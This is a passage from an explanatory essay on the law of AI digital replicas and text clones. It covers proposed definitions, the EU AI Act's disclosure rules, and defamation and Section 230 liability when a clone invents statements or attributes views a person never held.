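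Binker Cosen thinks this misses much of what matters. During a talk on deepfakes, she took a planned phone call and let her replica speak in her place. Nobody was deceived or lost work, but a company's software was speaking as her. She proposes defining a digital replica as a lasting, reusable system that is tied to a particular person and can produce their voice, appearance, behaviour or "expressive style" without them performing. This would include text clones, and she says a replica may speak on subjects the person never addressed.

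A definition that wide would need limits before it could become law. Chakrabarty and colleagues' models imitated the styles of living novelists, as parodists and ghostwriters do. Giving every writer control over anything in a similar style would restrict much legitimate work. A safer definition would cover only systems that someone presents as speaking for a named person, which would include Lennybot but not a novel in another author's style.

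Binker Cosen also worries about what happens after someone agrees to a replica. A user may want to keep her replica but stop the company from training other models on her recordings, and many services make her accept both or refuse both. If she deletes the replica, she can't check whether her data still influence the company's other models. Fenwick and Jurcys, writing for Tech Policy Press, would give people enforceable rights over their digital twins, including the right to delete them, and treat unauthorised copying as identity theft. So far, laws on digital replicas mostly cover permission to make or use one, not the person's control over it afterwards.

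The European Union's AI Act uses the term "deep fake" rather than "digital replica", and defines it as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The act mainly requires disclosure, so it gives people no general right to stop others from copying them. Like the American laws, the definition leaves out text, but a separate rule that people must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system also covers text clones. Someone in an EU country who wrote to Moe's clone should therefore learn that it is a machine, though not which of its opinions Moe actually holds.

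### Views the person never held

Lund's claim against Moe would be for defamation. In American law, this generally requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. The defendant must also have been at fault, which usually means having been careless when the person suing is a private individual like Lund.

Calling the clone a tool doesn't prove that Moe was careless. If the company had warned him that its clones sometimes invent facts about people, he was probably negligent to let one answer letters about a local dispute without reading its replies. If he had tested it for months without trouble, he has a better defence. A public figure suing Moe would find it much harder to win, because he would have to show that Moe knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it, and Moe never saw it. That would change if Moe received a complaint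 and left the clone running.

The company that runs the clone might also be liable. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what other people post. DeMott discusses a case in which the operator of a website edited and published an email that accused a woman of owning looted paintings. The court held that choosing and editing the message didn't make the operator its creator, so the statute would protect him if he had reasonably believed that it was meant for publication. A company whose clone made such an accusation would be in a weaker position, because its own model would have written it. Whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text is still unsettled.

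Warnings may protect the company better. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. It did so partly because the user had seen warnings about errors and had good reason not to take the answer as fact. A clone's operator could display similar warnings, but they would be less convincing beside an advertisement that promises the real person's views. The warnings also disappear when someone copies the answer and posts it elsewhere.

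A clone can also harm the person it imitates. The US Supreme Court recognised in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that an invented quotation can harm the supposed speaker's reputation, for example by attributing to him an attitude he doesn't hold. If strangers built a clone of Moe and it told the islanders that he despised their fishermen, he might be able to sue the strangers. He would have to show that people took the words as his, or as an accurate report of his opinion, and a clear label would make that harder. If he had set up the clone himself, the words would have come from his own tool, and his best hope would be a claim against the company under their contract.

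Many false attributions harm nobody's reputation. If the strangers' clone said that Moe wanted to ban second homes, it would misrepresent him on the island's most contested question, but the opinion isn't disgraceful. Defamation law would probably not help him, and the replica laws wouldn't either if the clone answered in plain text. He might have a claim if the strangers had used his name to sell something. Otherwise, he could only write to the newspaper to deny holding that opinion.
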